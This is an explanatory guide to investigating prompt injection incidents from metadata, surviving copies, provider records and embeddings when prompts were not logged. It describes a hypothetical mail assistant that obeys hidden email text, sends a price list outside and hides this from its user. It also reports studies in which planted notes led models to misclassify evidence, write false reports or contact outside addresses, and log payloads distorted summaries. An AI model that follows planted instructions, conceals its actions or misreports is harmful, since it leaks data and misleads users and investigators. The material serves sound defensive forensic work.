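# Reconstructing prompt injection incidents when prompts and responses were not logged

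## How a prompt injection unfolds, and why its text is often missing

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes text, called the payload, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The obvious way to investigate an attack is to read what the model received and what it wrote back, but many companies cannot do that. Their systems record who used an assistant, when, and with which model and tools, but either delete the prompts and responses after a while or never store them. Investigators then have to work from stray copies of the text, session records, traces in mail servers and file stores, and experiments on a rebuilt copy of the system.

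### The model call and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Each time the application uses the model (a call), it assembles a context window, which is all the text the model receives: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, any content the application has fetched, and the user's message. The model normally retains nothing between calls, so the application sends the whole history again each time.

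An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools. To open a file, for example, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

The documentation page *Agent activity logging* for Agent Development Kit, Google's framework for building agents, gives a small example. A user asks for the roll of a six-sided die, the model outputs a call to `roll_die` with six sides, and the application returns a 2. The next request to the model contains all of this in order, with the function's result labeled "user", like the person's question. Other formats give tool results a separate label. In either case, the model receives one run of text, and no label can force it to treat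 a passage as data rather than as an instruction.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the payload into the user's message to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the payload arrives in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or an issue title. For an investigator, the practical difference is that a direct attack runs under the attacker's account, while an indirect one runs under the account of a victim who did nothing unusual. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a 2026 blog post on incident response, points out that untrusted content can steer a model without the attacker compromising any credentials or machines.

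### One attack, five links

Suppose a company's staff use a mail assistant, an agent with three tools: `read_mail`, `read_file` and `send_mail`. One night an outsider sends Dana, who works in purchasing, an email that looks like a delivery notice. Below the notice, in white text on a white background, the sender instructs the assistant to send the company's supplier price list to an outside address and not to mention it. The next morning Dana asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. It reads three messages, opens the price list and sends it to the outside address. It then gives Dana a correct summary of the three messages, and she doesn't notice that it did anything else.

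Although the company is made up, the attack route is real. The same blog post cites an audit in which the security firm Trail of Bits used four prompt injection techniques to extract email data from an AI browser.

To say that a prompt injection caused the loss of the price list is to make five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Planting: the attacker put the payload somewhere the assistant could later read it, here Dana's mailbox.
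2. Retrieval: a tool fetched the item that contained the payload.
3. Entry: the payload itself reached the context window.
4. Following: the model wrote its tool calls because of the payload.
5. Effect: something changed outside the model, here a message with the price list attached leaving the company.

The chain can break at any point. A hostile email may sit unread for months, or land in a folder that the assistant never searches. Even if the assistant retrieves the email, the payload may not enter the context window, because applications often process what they fetch. An application might cut long messages short, pass on only the subject lines, or strip out invisible text (which would have protected Dana's company). Models don't follow many of the payloads that do enter, and since a model usually picks its words partly at random, the same context window can produce the theft on one run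 and a harmless summary on the next. Even if the model writes the tool call, it may have no effect, because the application asks the user to confirm it and the user declines, or because the mail server rejects the message.

Finding a hostile email in the mailbox doesn't prove that it caused the price list to leave the company. Even if the injection failed, Dana could have sent the file herself, someone could have stolen her login, or the assistant could have misread an ordinary request from a supplier who wanted "the current list".

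The links also differ in where their evidence is found. Planting and effect leave traces in systems separate from the model, in this case the mailbox and the mail server. Entry and following happen inside the model call, and the direct evidence for them is the text of that call. Even the full text proves only entry. It shows that the payload came before the tool call. If the two match in detail (the same file, the same odd address), that strongly suggests the model followed the payload but doesn't prove it.

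### Transcript and session metadata

A transcript is the full text of a session: prompts, retrieved content, responses, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Session metadata is the information recorded about a session other than its text, such as identity, time, model, token counts, resources and tool names.

Developers usually collect both through tracing, in which the software writes a timed record, called a span, for each operation. Agent Development Kit's *Agent activity traces* describes a typical arrangement. One span covers the agent's whole run. It contains spans for the model calls, which may themselves contain spans for the tools. A model-call span has fields for the model, the agent, the conversation, the user, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. The table shows Dana's session in both forms, with invented values.

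| Time and step | Transcript | Session metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02, model call | System prompt, three tool descriptions, Dana's request for a summary; the model's request to run `read_mail` for today | User dana, conversation c-4471, model name; 2,140 tokens in, 28 out |
| 09:14:04, tool | Full text of three emails, with the payload at the end of the second | `read_mail`, succeeded; three message identifiers |
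| 09:14:05, model call | All of the above again; the model's request to open the price list | 4,068 tokens in, 34 out |
| 09:14:07, tool | The contents of the price list | `read_file`, succeeded; supplier-prices.xlsx |
| 09:14:08, model call | All of the above again; the model's request to send the file, with the outside address | 6,702 tokens in, 61 out |
| 09:14:10, tool | Recipient, subject, attachment, confirmation of sending | `send_mail`, succeeded |
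| 09:14:11, model call | All of the above again; a summary of three emails that does not mention the file | 6,778 tokens in, 142 out |

Someone with the transcript can find the payload in a minute. The right-hand column alone shows only that the assistant read three emails, opened a price list and sent a message within nine seconds of a request. That is suspicious, but a request to mail the price list to a colleague could have produced much the same rows, and the column includes neither Dana's request nor the recipient's address.

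The invented company also logs more metadata than many systems do, because its developers chose to record message identifiers and file names.

### Why nobody kept the text

Privacy is the best reason for not logging the text. A mail assistant's transcript contains other people's mail. Engineers who maintain the service need to see its traces every day, but most of them should not be reading Dana's mail, let alone that of the people who write to her.

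Another reason the text is often missing is its volume, which agents increase. The four requests in the table add up to 19,688 input tokens, although the finished conversation is only 6,920 tokens long, because each request repeats the earlier ones. If every call adds about the same amount of text, logging each request in full over a session of n calls takes up roughly (n + 1)/2 times the length of the final text, or about twenty times for forty calls.

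Both reasons appear in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records software keeps of its own operation, and these conventions specify which fields a span, the record of a model call, should have. They describe instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, and they mention storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules for operational and user data. They therefore recommend that instrumentation not capture this content by default but let users opt in.

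The opt-in class covers input and output messages, the system prompt, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. When an agent searches a document store, both the search query and the list of returned documents are opt-in, even though the list need only contain each document's identifier and relevance score. A system on default settings may therefore record that a search took place but not which documents it returned, leaving it uncertain whether a particular document was retrieved.

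These are recommendations in a specification still marked as in development, and practice varies. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span, so a span without text may point to text elsewhere. The conventions also let instrumentation filter or truncate input messages, so a company that opted in may still be missing the end of a long email, where Dana's payload was.

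Vendors have largely followed the default of leaving capture off. In Agent Development Kit's *TelemetryConfig*, prompt capture is off to prevent leaks of personal data and out-of-memory errors. NVIDIA's *content capture*, a page on its software for filtering model inputs and outputs, advises developers to turn capture on only when they need it and to check that the storage's retention policy meets their data-protection duties. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry*, however, has developers turn message capture on, and the messages go to log events instead of spans. An investigator who opened only the traces of such a system would wrongly conclude that the text was not recorded.

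The switch is also easy to set incorrectly. In Agent Development Kit it is an environment variable, a setting supplied from outside the program, with four permitted values. The framework also accepts "true" or "1", which capture text in log events, and treats any value it does not recognise as "no content". A developer who typed "yes" would get no text, and might learn this only after an incident. However, at the INFO level, the default for the framework's web server, the Python version's ordinary log includes the name and arguments of each tool that runs. The address to which the assistant sent the price list could therefore be in that log even if it is missing from the trace.

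### An upgrade that removed the text

A company can also lose the text of its prompts and responses without deciding to. Up to version 0.4.0, the Go edition of Google's Agent Development Kit put the full model request and response on its trace spans. One team copied the conversations from these spans into its own monitoring system. Google's release notes for version 0.5.0 list new tracing under the OpenTelemetry conventions and, as a cleanup, the removal of the old model-call spans. After upgrading, the team found that the conversations were gone and complained to the project that there was no setting to bring them back, although OpenTelemetry's rule calls for one.

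How Google resolved the complaint is only partly clear. Google's *Releases* page lists structured OpenTelemetry logging among the changes in version 0.6.0, and the current documentation shows Go developers how to turn on prompt capture. That option probably arrived in version 0.6.0, but no entry in the release notes mentions the complaint. Version 0.5.0 had already introduced a logging plugin, though a team would have had to attach it before an incident. The current documentation describes a plugin of that kind that prints user messages, model requests and responses to the console.

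A company that upgraded without reading the release notes would have full conversations up to the day of the upgrade and only metadata afterwards. Investigators need to know which version was running on the day of the incident, because the current version, or the one the developers remember, may behave differently.

### Text that expired, or that someone else holds

Some companies record the text but don't keep it long enough. *When the AI lies to its own logs* gives the usual lifetime of the relevant data as seven to thirty days. It cites no source for that range, which is best read as one practitioner's experience, but even thirty days is short for this kind of attack. A payload can wait in a mailbox for weeks, and Dana's summary gave her no reason to report anything. If the company learns of the leak when a competitor undercuts its prices the following quarter, a thirty-day log from that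 morning will already have been deleted. The post also warns that an agent with write access to its own logs could follow a payload that tells it to suppress or falsify them, though it describes no case in which this happened.

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the model's provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after returning the answer. Companies with confidential data have good reason to ask for such terms. The agreement binds only the provider, so the customer's own application can still log the text. If the application is left on its default of not logging, neither party should have a copy. Some providers have kept text despite a no-retention setting, however, so the contract alone does not prove that no copy exists.

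With a ready-made assistant, by contrast, often only the provider has the text, because the customer never runs the code that assembles the context window. The customer gets an administrator's log, which may hold only metadata, as Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistants does, and has to ask the provider for anything more. If Dana can still open her chat history, it would show her request and the harmless summary, but normally not the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the raw text of the emails the assistant fetched, where the payload was.

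## Preserving evidence and finding surviving copies of the text

A company that did not log its assistant's prompts and responses may still find some of them on the machine that ran the agent, in the mailbox that received the payload, in a compliance archive, or with the model's provider. Many of these copies expire, and ordinary repairs can destroy others. Investigators should therefore stop deletion first, copy the configuration and memory before anyone patches the system, and then search for the text.

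### Stopping deletion and copying the system

Restarting the assistant with a fix and deleting the hostile email can each destroy evidence, but a security team that discovers an injection will want to do both.

Restarting OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, can destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts or when someone changes the logging settings. An instance that has run for a week may therefore still have a week of logs, but restarting it to apply a patch would delete all but the last day's. Turning up the logging to catch a second attack could also delete them.

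Quarantining the email protects Dana as well as deleting it would, and it keeps the evidence. Microsoft requires administrators to lift every legal hold and retention policy on the mailbox before they can remove a message so completely that later searches cannot find it. A mistake at that point can permanently delete other data. Microsoft also lets administrators respond to incidents by deleting AI prompts and responses, up to ten items per mailbox at a time, but a team that did this before exporting the items would lose the text it was looking for.

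The safer first step is a hold, which is an instruction to the storage system not to delete anything in a given mailbox or site. On Microsoft 365, a hold can save even text whose retention period has ended. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistants, a background job that typically takes one to seven days moves expired messages to a hidden folder. They stay there for at least a day, and the job's next run deletes them permanently. A message with a one-day retention period can therefore take up to 16 days to disappear. Investigators can search the text until it is permanently deleted, even if the user has deleted the chat, and a hold suspends that permanent deletion.

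Holds don't cover all Copilot data, as davidrobbins explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. They don't protect Copilot's memories, the details it saves about a user between conversations, so investigators have to export those separately. A mailbox hold also doesn't cover Copilot Pages, which are documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

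The next step is to copy the assistant's system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions, model and software versions, and any memory it keeps between sessions. A patch overwrites some of these, and the assistant overwrites others as it works. Gruber and Hilgert note that the same request can produce different outcomes at different times because an agent's memory, files and tools change. An image of the whole disk is the best copy because it includes files that nobody thought to ask for. Investigators should also record the image's hash, a short value computed from its data, so that others can check later that the image is unaltered.

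### What an agent leaves on its own disk

To search a disk image efficiently, investigators need to know where the software stores its data. To find this out for OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert first read its source code, then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They carried out one action at a time, such as installing the program, configuring it or sending it a request, and saved an image of the disk after each. They compared each image with the one before to list the files that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They then filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

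OpenClaw stored almost everything in `.openclaw`, a hidden directory in the user's home directory. The most valuable files are the session transcripts. If Dana's assistant had been OpenClaw, the text could have been on the assistant's disk even if her company's monitoring system held only metadata. The result of `read_mail` would include the hostile email, showing that the assistant had retrieved it, and the arguments of `send_mail` would include the outside address.

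When a session is deleted, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but adds ".deleted" and a time to the file's name and drops the session from its index. An investigator who works from the index will therefore miss the complete file. The runtime logs separately record the start and end of each tool run, so investigators can check transcripts against them for as long as the logs are kept. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone, or the agent itself, altered the transcript.

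OpenClaw also keeps backups of its configuration file, each with the time of its last change. The newest backup from before the incident approximates the settings in force at the time, and the differences between successive backups show what changed. The agent's memory consists mostly of plain text files, including a dated log for each day on which it saved something. The program instructs the agent to read the two latest logs at the start of a session, and inserts a separate file of curated memories into the system prompt. A payload saved to memory one day could therefore affect a session the next day, even if that session fetched no hostile content. If the agent edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript contains the edit, and investigators can work backwards from it to earlier versions. The transcript does not contain edits that a person made by hand.

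Gruber and Hilgert did not find the context window on the disk, because OpenClaw assembles it afresh for each call and keeps no copy. OpenClaw sometimes saves a report of which files it inserted and how many characters each contributed. In long sessions, it also replaces older conversation with a summary and marks in the transcript where this happened. From that point on, the model may have received only a paraphrase of the payload, or none of it. Even with a complete OpenClaw transcript, then, investigators can only infer that the payload entered the context window, although the inference is strong if the tool returned the payload just before the suspicious call.

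There is weaker evidence that the model followed the email's instruction. The transcripts can include the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates before it answers or acts. A passage of reasoning that cites the instruction would be good evidence, but OpenClaw can only save what the provider returns, and several leading models return only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cue that had shaped their answer. A model may therefore have followed the payload even if its saved reasoning doesn't mention it.

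They sort all these artifacts, the files and records that software leaves behind, into five classes. They then apply the classes to AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, and to the ChatGPT mobile app. For both systems, they rely on other researchers' published findings and run no new tests.

| Class of artifact | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text or summaries; changes of model | None on disk; fragments of responses in working memory | Model version only |
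| Identity and configuration | Settings and their backups, persona files, credentials | System prompt, agent definitions and model settings in the developer's scripts | Preferences, account details, custom instructions, login tokens |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, user profile, search index | Nothing on disk | Stored conversations |
| Communication | Messages from each channel, attachments | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
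| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, records of scheduled tasks | None | Almost none |

An investigator examining an AutoGen system would therefore recover the system prompt, but not the conversation or the tool calls unless the developers had added their own logging. The earlier study did not look for reasoning or structured records of actions, which may explain part of that gap. Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw did not examine working memory or network traffic or test how long the traces last, and the program changes quickly. OpenClaw's agent also left different files on repeated runs of the same request, so a missing file doesn't prove that nothing happened.

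Some applications keep a client cache, a copy of data on the user's own device. The ChatGPT app, for example, stores conversations in a database on Android and in JSON files on iPhones. This cache could be enough to recover the payload of a direct injection. If the injection was indirect, the cache helps to show what the user did or didn't ask for, as Dana's chat history does, but establishes none of the five links. Mail programs keep caches too, so a laptop that has been offline since the attack may still hold an email that someone has deleted from the server. Investigators should copy such a device before reconnecting it, since the next synchronisation could remove the message.

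### The email, page or issue that carried the payload

The original item is the best evidence that someone planted the payload, and it is often the only place where the full payload survives. A screenshot of Dana's delivery notice would not show the payload, which is white text on a white background. Forwarding the message may alter its formatting and drops the original headers, which record when the message arrived and by what route. Investigators should export the raw message and read its source.

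Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, use the term perception gap for cases in which a software tool, a human examiner and a language model perceive different things in the same item. A model that reads extracted text receives white text that a person using an ordinary viewer would miss, while a person can read words inside a picture that a text-only model cannot. Investigators therefore need to see the item as the assistant's tools delivered it to the model.

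Emails rarely change after delivery, but web pages and issues can change, and an attacker can remove the payload once it has worked. Wikis and issue trackers usually keep earlier versions, with the time and author of each edit. If the attacker deleted the whole issue, the tracker's notification emails to subscribers may still contain the original title and text. For an outside web page, investigators can look for copies in public archives or in the company's web proxy. Those copies are less certain evidence because a site can serve an AI agent a different page from the one it serves everyone else.

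The dates matter as much as the text, because a payload added to an issue after the agent's session ended cannot have affected that session. A payload that was already there could have, but showing that the agent retrieved it takes separate evidence, such as a message identifier in the session metadata or a request in the web server's log.

### Copilot conversations in eDiscovery

Prompts and responses from Microsoft's Copilot assistants may still exist even though the audit log lacks their text. According to davidrobbins, Microsoft 365 stores them as individual messages in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Investigators can search that mailbox with Purview eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for searching a company's data in legal cases and investigations, and filter by Copilot activity and date range.

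A keyword search is less reliable because it returns only items that contain the keyword. If Dana had been using Copilot, a search for the attacker's address would have found the hostile email but missed her conversation, because neither she nor the assistant mentioned the address. An optional setting adds the rest of a conversation within 12 hours of each match, but it doesn't help when nothing in the conversation matches. Another setting collects the SharePoint and OneDrive files that a prompt or response refers to.

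The archive returns the conversation as the user had it. Dana's prompt would show that she asked only for a summary, which would rule out the innocent explanation that she had asked for the price list to be sent somewhere. The stored responses also include links and references, and a reference to the hostile email would be evidence that the assistant retrieved it. But the archive doesn't contain the assembled context window, so it cannot directly establish that the email entered it. For AI applications other than Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio, the company has the text only if it had already set up a policy to capture it.

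An investigator can also mistake a technical obstacle for missing text. In 2024, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How Microsoft Copilot Generates Compliance Records* reported that Copilot's responses seemed to be missing from these stored messages and that Microsoft's own viewer could not display them. The responses were stored in base64, which encodes data as a string of letters and digits, and an ordinary decoder recovered them. Microsoft later closed the programming interface that some administrators' scripts had used to read the hidden folder, according to the same site's *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*. Those scripts now get a "forbidden" error, which means only that they need a newer interface.

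### Records that the provider holds

The model's provider receives the whole context window on every call, even if the customer's application, such as OpenClaw, keeps no copy. If the provider logged the request, its record is the most direct evidence that the injected text entered the context window. If the record includes the response, it also shows which tool call the model wrote next. With a ready-made assistant, the provider may also have the tool results, which can show that the text was retrieved.

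Whether the customer can get these records depends largely on the contract. A provider that keeps prompts for its own purposes, such as detecting abuse, may have no duty to search them for a customer, and may be unwilling to release text that contains other people's data. A useful clause would require the provider to preserve records within hours of a request, before the parties have agreed who may see them. It would also require the provider to hand over the full requests and responses, not a summary, and set the format and deadline. If a reseller or hosting company stands between the customer and the company that runs the model, these duties have to bind each of them, because each may hold a different part of the record.

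The request should be narrow enough for the provider to act on. Dana's company could supply the account, conversation identifier, model name and minute of the calls, all of which are in its metadata. If the provider says it has nothing, the company should ask whether the provider deleted the records, never made them, or searched and found none. Backups or a wider search might still turn up the records unless the provider never made them.

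### Recovering text from embeddings

Some assistants search documents by meaning, using a model called an embedder. The embedder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The application saves the embeddings in a vector store. If the original passages are gone but the embeddings remain, investigators may be able to recover some of the text from them.

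They should first check whether the store contains the passages as well. OpenClaw's search index does, in the same database as the embeddings. Where only the numbers remain, the task is to find the text x whose embedding φ(x) comes closest to the stored embedding e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. No computer can try every possible text, so Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess the text from its embedding (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, 2023). Their method embeds the guess, and a second model uses the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to write a better guess. This repeats for up to 50 rounds. The most accurate version follows several candidates at once and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

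Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial embedders, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives some results from both studies. Their figures are not directly comparable because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds, followed one candidate, and ignored capitalization.

| Study | Text | Embedder | Recovered exactly |
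|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 8.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 26.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related instructions | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
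| Elaasar and Lopes | General instructions | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Short pieces of code | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 9.8% |

The 92% figure that made the method known applies to short passages like those it was trained on. Accuracy falls steeply with length, and an email is usually longer than 81 tokens. The errors also tend to fall in the details an investigator most needs. In one clinical note, the method changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but got most of the rest nearly right. A reconstruction of Dana's email might recover the instruction to send a price list but get one letter of the address wrong.

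The computing required is a further obstacle. For the OpenAI embedder, Elaasar and Lopes trained the two models for about 61 hours on five high-end graphics processors, and they needed access to the embedder throughout. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that works on embedders it was not trained on, which would avoid some of that computing. If a company added noise to its embeddings, as is often suggested for privacy, it may have made reconstruction impossible. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search results got only about 2% worse.

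Embeddings are probably more useful for testing a suspicion than for recovering an unknown text. If investigators have the hostile email from the mailbox, they can split it into passages as the application did, compute the embeddings with the same embedder, and look for them in the store. The match has to be almost perfect, because even a similarity of 0.99 is compatible with different wording. In the 81-token test, the reconstructions averaged 0.99 similarity to the originals, but only 8% were exact. An exact match would establish that the payload was planted in the store, where the assistant could find it, but not whether any search returned the passage.

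### Using a language model to read hostile evidence

A search for surviving copies of the injected text can yield thousands of emails, logs and files, and investigators may want to sort them with a language model. But the text they are looking for can make that model misbehave too.

Breitinger and colleagues showed that text on a seized disk can manipulate a model used to examine it. They planted plain text notes on synthetic disk images and had a small model, gemma-4-12b, examine them through Autopsy, a widely used forensic program. In the first test, the disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that they showed triceratopses. When asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. In the second, a note led the model to find a writable folder on the examiner's computer and save a report there falsely stating that the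 disk was corrupt. In the third, the model considered that the note might be an attack but still followed it and contacted an outside web address, which in a real case could have warned the suspect.

These examples each come from a single run, so they show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work. The researchers also tried other models. The attacks succeeded less often on larger ones, and in many runs the model never opened the note. The first attack needed only permission to read, while the second and third needed the examiner to have let the model write files or use the network.

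*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured success rates for a related case, in which the payload sits in a security log. An attacker controls many log fields, such as the address a program requests or the user name it tries. The researchers generated synthetic logs and put payloads in the malicious entries, then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four types of payload and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries.

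Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless, but with no defence, payloads that claimed to come from an administrator succeeded 68% of the time. Payloads that imitated the end of the log and then an official verdict distorted 96% of summaries with no defence, and 38% when the model could only choose between prepared sentences. Across all tasks and payloads, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. A newer or larger model might do better, but even a far lower success rate would matter in an investigation that may depend on one email.

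The distorted summaries were also hard to spot. In the undefended condition with the 96% rate, none of the summaries explicitly called the entry harmless. They left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. An investigator who read only the summaries would have no reason to look further.

Breitinger and colleagues conclude that the output of a model that has read seized evidence is a hypothesis that must be verified before it is reported as a finding. The same rule suits any investigation of a prompt injection. The model should work on a copy of the evidence, without network access or permission to write files. These limits protect the computer, but injected text can still distort the model's conclusions. Before the model starts, investigators can plant a harmless test instruction in the material to see whether their set-up obeys it. The model should name the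 message or log field behind each claim so that a person can check the original. Claims that an item is harmless need the most checking, because an attacker would want the model to make them. In Dana's case, an ordinary text search of the raw messages for the outside address would find the payload without exposing a model to it.

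## What session metadata can and cannot establish

If no copy of the text turns up, investigators have to work from session metadata. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, that metadata is in the audit record, whose fields Microsoft documents. An audit record can show that Copilot opened a particular email or file for a particular account. It cannot by itself show that the email or file contained instructions, that the model followed them, what the response disclosed, or what the user intended. Of the five links in a prompt injection, the record can establish retrieval and, if Copilot created or changed a file, part of the effect.

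### User, time and application

Microsoft Purview automatically writes Copilot audit records for any organisation that has auditing turned on, and keeps them for 180 days by default. Records for other companies' AI applications cost extra, and an administrator has to turn them on. A company may therefore have good metadata for Copilot but none for another chatbot that the same employee used.

If Dana's company had used a Copilot agent with the same access as its mail assistant, her request for a summary would have produced a single record, because one record usually covers one prompt and its response.

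The user field proves which account made the request. It suggests that the account's owner made it, but someone with the owner's password would leave the same entry. The record also includes the user's region. An unexpected region is a good reason to check the owner's sign-ins, but the expected region rules out very little.

The time field establishes when the interaction took place, which rules out any email that arrived later. It doesn't give the order of events within the interaction. Microsoft's list of common properties has no separate time for each resource, so if the record lists both the delivery notice and the price list, investigators can't tell which Copilot opened first. The order matters because the delivery notice can't have caused Copilot to open the price list if Copilot opened the price list first.

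Several fields identify the Copilot application, the program in which the user reached it, the agent and its version, and the model's name, version and publisher. From these, investigators can establish which system to rebuild if they want to replay the attack, but not how an administrator had configured it. The `Contexts` field identifies what the user was working in at the time, such as a document or a Teams meeting. If the price list appears there, Dana probably had it open, which would give Copilot an innocent reason to read it. If it appears only among the resources Copilot accessed, she could still have named it in her prompt.

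"Bing" in the `AppHost` field means that the user reached Copilot through the Edge browser, an Office mobile app or one of Microsoft's websites, not that Copilot searched the web. A web search appears as `BingWebSearch` in the plugin field. That value proves that Copilot drew on the public web, so a web page could have carried the payload, but it doesn't identify the page.

Purview also creates a separate type of record when a user copies or exports what Copilot wrote. If Dana's account had one a minute after her request, investigators would have to consider that she might have moved the information herself.

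### Resources and plugins

`AccessedResources` is the most useful field for investigating an injection. For each file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, it can include an identifier, name, type, location and sensitivity label, the action (commonly read, create or modify) and whether the action succeeded. An entry showing a successful read of the delivery notice would prove that Copilot retrieved it. Investigators could then use the identifier to find that email in the mailbox and read its source.

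A successful read suggests that the payload entered the context window, but it does not show how much of the item Copilot passed to the model. For a file, it also does not show which version Copilot read, since Microsoft's list of properties includes no version number or hash. If an outsider could edit the file, investigators have to match the time of the interaction against the file's version history.

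Copilot can also open a file without using it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* notes that Copilot may access files only briefly while it looks for information to answer a prompt. The price list could therefore appear in Dana's record even if no price appeared in the response. The entry also wouldn't prove that the list left the company. Microsoft doesn't include sending among the common actions it names, so the proof has to come from the mail server.

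The `PolicyDetails` property now covers cases in which a policy blocked or restricted Copilot's access. An older version of Microsoft's documentation describes it more loosely, as covering cases in which Copilot "referred to a policy". A `PolicyDetails` entry in an old record therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a policy kept Copilot out of the file.

Microsoft describes the plugin field, `AISystemPlugin`, as listing the plugins enabled for the interaction, but describes the name inside it as that of the plugin Copilot used. Unless a test on the company's own system shows that the field lists only plugins Copilot used, a mail plugin listed there proves only that Copilot had a way to send mail. The documented properties are the plugin's name, identifier and version, so the field would not include the outside address even if the plugin had sent the message.

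### Message identifiers and detection flags

The `Messages` field holds an identifier for the prompt and one for each response, a marker for which message is the prompt, and a jailbreak flag. It doesn't contain the text of the messages, although a Microsoft training page describes it as showing "prompts and responses". Microsoft doesn't currently use the field's `Size` property, so investigators can't learn even the length of the messages from this record.

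The identifiers can still help match the interaction to a conversation stored in eDiscovery. If the matching message is missing there, it has probably expired or been deleted. The two identifiers in Microsoft's example also look like millisecond timestamps, 442 milliseconds apart. Microsoft doesn't document this, so an investigator should test it on a session of known timing before relying on it.

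A true `JailbreakDetected` value on a message proves that Microsoft's detector classified the prompt as a possible jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions. The field probably wouldn't help in Dana's case, because the attack wasn't in her prompt.

The relevant flag for her is `XPIADetected`, which applies to each resource. XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. A true value on the delivery notice would prove that the detector flagged that email and suggest that it contained something that looked like instructions. It would not show whether Copilot blocked the payload, ignored it or followed it.

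A false value for the injection detector's flag is weaker evidence against an attack than it appears. Successful payloads are disproportionately ones the detector missed, so an investigator should generally expect the flag to be false even when an attack succeeded.

A missing flag is even weaker evidence. The older version of Microsoft's schema includes neither `XPIADetected` nor the property for whether an access succeeded, so records from that period may lack both, regardless of what the email contained. The sample entries in the current documentation also omit the two detection flags. Investigators should look at recent records from their own system before treating a missing flag as a negative result.

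### Which claims the record supports

The table applies these limits to Dana's session, assuming the record lists successful reads of the delivery notice and the price list.

| Claim | What the audit record contributes | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's account used Copilot at 09:14 | Proves it | The record is enough |
| Dana herself made the request | Suggests it | Sign-in records, her device, her own account |
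| Copilot opened the hostile email | Proves it | The record is enough |
| The email contained instructions | Does not show it; a true `XPIADetected` flag would suggest it | The raw email |
| The instructions entered the context window | Suggests it | The provider's copy of the request |
| Copilot opened the price list because of the email | Is compatible with it, but does not give the order of the two reads | No single source; a transcript and a replay can make it likely |
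| The response disclosed prices | Shows only that Copilot had access to them | The stored response |
| The price list left the company | Does not show it | The mail server's records |
| Dana wanted the list sent | Does not show it either way | Her prompt, in eDiscovery or her chat history |
| Copilot opened no other file | Suggests it weakly | A second record of the same session, and tests of the logging |

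The two entries marked as proof are only as reliable as the log, and a worried manager may read more into them than they prove. A finding that Copilot accessed the price list at 09:14 is consistent with Copilot having leaked it then, but does not prove that it did.

### Microsoft's investigator playbook

On 9 June 2026, Microsoft announced a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI, a set of cloud services for building AI applications. TechInformed, a technology news site, gives the title as *See What Happened: A Practitioner's Playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI Services*. The playbook's method has three stages, which Microsoft calls scope, context and signal.

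At the scope stage, investigators list who used the AI system, when, and through which service. Dana's company might know only that a competitor has its price list. The scope would then be every account that could open the file, over several months.

Investigators then add context: which resources each interaction touched, what data it may have exposed, and whether this fits the person's normal work. Dana's session would not stand out at this stage, because she works in purchasing and her assistant could be expected to open a supplier price list. Opening it was suspicious because she had asked only for a summary of her mail, but her request isn't in the record. An investigator would have to look up the three emails and notice that one came from a stranger.

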